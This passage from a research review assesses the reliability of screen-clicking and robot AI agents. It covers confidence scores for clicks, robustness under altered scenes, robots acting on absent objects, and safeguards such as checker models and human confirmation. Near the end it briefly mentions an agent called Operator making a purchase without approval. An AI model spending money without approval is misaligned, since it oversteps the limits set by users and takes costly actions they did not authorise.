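Wang and colleagues then use clicks with known answers to set a threshold for accepting clicks. With 95% probability, the share of errors among accepted clicks stays below a limit the user chooses, as long as later screens resemble those used to set the threshold. Clicks that don't meet the threshold go to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Holo1.5-7B alone was right 52.4% of the time and Gemini 53.3%, but together they reached 58.7%, so they must often have failed on different screens.

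That result came with an error limit of 34%, the strictest in the published comparison. For another model, GTA1-7B, no threshold could guarantee an error rate of even 42%. If a wrong click is ten times as bad as asking, accepting a click with a 34% chance of error is, on average, 3.4 times as bad as asking. The guarantee is sound but far too weak for approving payments.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, found a cheaper signal in the digits of the coordinates. A model that hesitates between 502 and 508 will probably hit the same button either way, but one that hesitates between 502 and 602 may hit a different one. Their score, PACE, therefore weights the entropy $H$ of each digit by its place value. For a three-digit coordinate,

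$$\text{PACE} = -\frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}} + 10\,H_{\text{tens}} + H_{\text{units}}}{111}$$

For one correct click, the entropy was 0.19 for the hundreds digit and 2.29 for the units digit. For one wrong click, the values were 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average over the digits makes the correct click look less certain than the wrong one (1.41 compared with 0.92), while the weighted average correctly makes it look more certain (0.35 compared with 1.90). When the researchers asked the model whether each click was right, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.98 both times.

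The table shows the AUROC of several methods on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Source of confidence | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Probability of "yes, the click is right" | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Mean token probability | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Spread of ten clicks (SafeGround) | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Digit entropy, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
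| Digit entropy, weighted (PACE) | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Stated confidence was worse than chance for all three agents. SafeGround did worse than plain token probability here, though it did better on the four models where Wang and colleagues could compare the two. Most of PACE's advantage comes from using only the digits, since the weighting adds only 0.01 to 0.03.

PACE ranks clicks but doesn't estimate the probability that a click is right, and mean token probability is a poor substitute for that estimate. EvoCUA-8B's mean token probability averaged 0.83 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where 35% of its clicks were right, and 0.88 on the easier ScreenSpot-v2, where 91% were right.

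Li and colleagues report that refusing the least certain 30% of EvoCUA-8B's clicks would have stopped 56.1% of the wrong ones on ScreenSpot-Pro and 72.2% on ScreenSpot-v2. The ScreenSpot-Pro figure can't cover all the clicks, because at 35% accuracy, 56.1% of the wrong clicks would be 36% of the total, more than the agent refused. TheNUMBERS fit an accuracy of about 55%, so the calculation probably left out some clicks, perhaps those whose coordinates didn't have three digits.

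### The best method depends on the model

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of measuring confidence on four open models and four sets of screens. It also tests the eight methods that need no access to a model's internals, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The methods were ranked by AUROC for each combination of model and set of screens. The rankings for open models had an average correlation of 0.705, and the highest correlation, 0.969, was between one model's rankings on two sets of screens. But the correlation between the rankings for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and those for the closed models averaged only 0.08 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. Chance can easily change a ranking of eight methods, so the individual correlations mean little. Still, the average gives no reason to choose a method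 for a closed model because it worked on an open one.

Methods that read the model's internal state did best in 13 of the 16 open-model combinations, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 across all 16, but users of closed models can't apply them. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-v2 and 0.524 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini result is odd because the model hit the target only 44.7% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter open model hit it 88.3% of the time on the same screens. Something in the set-up, such as the format of the coordinates, may have caused many of Gemini's errors and made them easy to recognise.

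Clicks can also miss by different distances. The method that best detected errors was also the best at ranking them by size in only 2 of the 16 open-model combinations. Kumar and colleagues also drew a circle around each click, large enough to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the open models needed circles with a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels, large enough to cover much of a screen.

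None of these three studies tested whether a better confidence score helps an agent finish a whole task. The evidence on longer tasks comes mainly from agents that work with text and software tools. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

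Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and robustness on whole tasks for 15 models. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than their combined reliability score. One of the score's three parts is based on the Brier score, which tends to improve with accuracy anyway, so even the small gain may overstate the improvement in reliability. Unlike ChEF, they also include consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

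### Changed scenes and screens

The best evidence that agents need robustness comes from robots. The models that control them turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven aspects of these tasks, including lighting, background and camera position. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting position.

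Newer models do better but have the same weakness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models under six of these kinds of change, and the best model averaged 85.3%. Across all six models, success averaged 58.3% with a moved camera and 60.4% with changes to the robot. Changes in lighting did little harm. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score on the original tasks but averaged 73.9% on the altered ones, and only 40.2% with a moved camera. Anyone who expected the camera to move would therefore have been wrong to choose a model by its score on the original tasks.

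Many still-image tests concentrate on noise, blur, weather and compression, so they would miss faults that don't show up in the image, such as a motor moving further than the model commanded. *LIBERO-RIG* tested nine models with 500 attempts per condition and found that training on altered images didn't protect them against such faults.

Screen agents have similar problems. *RealGUINoise* (2026) ran seven agents on pairs of clean and disturbed tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance. The agents completed fewer of the disturbed tasks and behaved unsafely more often. Even when they succeeded, they often took very different steps than on the clean tasks, which checking only the final result wouldn't detect.

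The evidence on driving comes mostly from models answering questions, and neither study discussed here shows how a car would behave. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that damaged images hardly affected most models' scores, although people did clearly worse. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with no image at all, evidently by producing plausible answers from the question, so the stable scores don't necessarily mean the models saw better than people. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested five newer models on four sets of questions and found that the effect of damage on accuracy and confidence varied with the model, the questions and the number of camera views.

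### Acting on things that aren't there

A robot can act on an object that isn't there, as well as describe one. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed salad dressing from a scene and then told a robot to put it in a basket. The robot reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they left the dressing in place and replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

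This may be a memorised movement rather than a hallucination. *LangForce* (2026) shows how a robot can succeed on a test by relying on memorised movements. A robot model trained without any instructions had a success rate of 44.6% across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The scene nearly always revealed which task to do, so following instructions barely improved the success rate. Such a robot could fail to notice a missing object even if the model it was built from would correctly answer a question about whether the object was there.

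Planning errors are closer to hallucination in the ordinary sense. *HEAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot told to put knives in a dishwasher when the kitchen has no dishwasher. The language model that plans the robot's actions may include one in the plan anyway. The study tried four changes to the request or the scene, and direct contradictions between the two caused the most hallucination in nearly every model. These planners take a description of the scene as input, so errors in visual perception can't explain the result.

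Teaching a robot to stop searching can make it stop too early. In *VLN-NF*, agents looked for objects that didn't exist. Some chose a similar object or searched indefinitely, but simply letting an agent report "not found" could make it give up too soon. The robots in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) also tended to stop too soon or explore too long. A fair test has to include objects that are present but hard to find, just as a test of whether a model declines questions has to include some it can answer.

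*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) could help separate the causes. Some of its instructions contradict themselves, so a robot can reject them from the text alone, while others name an object missing from the scene. A model that rejects only the self-contradictory ones probably has trouble checking instructions against the scene.

### Do scores on still images predict any of this?

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built robot models from nine open vision-language models, adding less than 1% new parameters and training them all the same way. Scores on standard tests of general ability predicted success well in Calvin, one of three simulators, but had no apparent relation to success in the other two. Kosmos-2, which did badly in ChEF, beat the much newer Qwen2.5-VL in some environments. Training a model first on skills such as pointing or judging depth didn't reliably make it better at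 controlling a robot.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. Each model made only 96 attempts in one simulator, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The choice of still-image test also matters. *Robobench* (2025) repeated the procedure with eight models and found that perception scores predicted success in Calvin, while scores for knowing how objects can be used were the best predictor in LIBERO.

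A model can also understand a task but fail to carry it out. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested robot models on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar scenes they often headed for the right object but then moved badly. Training on robot movements could also weaken the original model's general reasoning, so a property measured before that training may not hold afterward.

These studies compare models' accuracy and skills with their success at tasks. They don't test whether a low ECE or a good POPE score on still images predicts fewer serious mistakes when a model acts, a link that Shi and colleagues' claim depends on. Someone choosing a model for a robot should therefore measure the model's calibration and hallucination on the robot's own tasks, after the robot training.

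### What can stand in for a missing property

A company uses a model as part of a larger system, and other parts of that system can make up for a weak model. Suppose a second model checks every step, catches four out of five errors and raises no false alarms, and the agent can correct whatever the checker catches. Even if the agent is uncalibrated, one that is right 95% of the time per step then performs like one that is right 99% of the time, and completes 82% of its 20-step tasks instead of 36%.

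A second model that checks an agent has to make different mistakes from the agent. Lin and colleagues point out that agreement between models is weak evidence if the models share their errors, and that if they share all of them, any number of votes counts as one. A second model also doesn't always remove the need for confidence estimates. SafeGround, for example, uses the first model's uncertainty to decide which clicks to send to Gemini.

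An image-quality check could reject the very dark photographs on which confidence was unreliable in Ferdous's tests. It would not detect that someone had turned the camera slightly, because the picture would still be sharp and bright.

Human confirmation works best for rare actions where a mistake would be serious. If a wrong step has a loss of $L = 10$ and each request for confirmation has a loss of $D = 1$, asking before each of 20 steps gives a total loss of 20, while an agent that never asks and gets 95% of steps right has an average loss of 10. With $L = 100$, that average rises to 100, and asking is clearly better. Requiring approval therefore makes sense for payments and deletions but not for opening a menu. Operator's unapproved purchase suggests that the software around the model should enforce this rule in case the model doesn't follow it.

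These substitutes weaken the claim that the model itself must have every property. The properties still matter, because an agent that often needs correcting is slower and more expensive to run.

### Which properties have evidence from agents?

The direct evidence is strongest for robustness, because changing the scene or the screen made the same agents fail more often. For calibration, good evidence shows that some confidence scores can identify wrong clicks, but the claim that this helps with whole tasks still rests mostly on argument. Robots and planners clearly do act on absent objects and ignore instructions, but it is less clear how many of these failures come from weaknesses in the abilities that still-image tests measure and how many come from memorised movements.

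The case for in-context learning rests on argument, because none of these agent studies varied the number of demonstrations to see whether the agent did better. Demonstrations could help with personalised screens, where a user might show the agent how their own software is laid out. A factory robot that repeats one task may never need demonstrations, because it has already learned the task in training.

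The case for good prose is even weaker, because an agent that outputs only coordinates or movements can do its job without writing a sentence. But language matters when the agent has to ask for approval. A person who reads "Pay the invoice?" can't decide sensibly without knowing the amount and the recipient.
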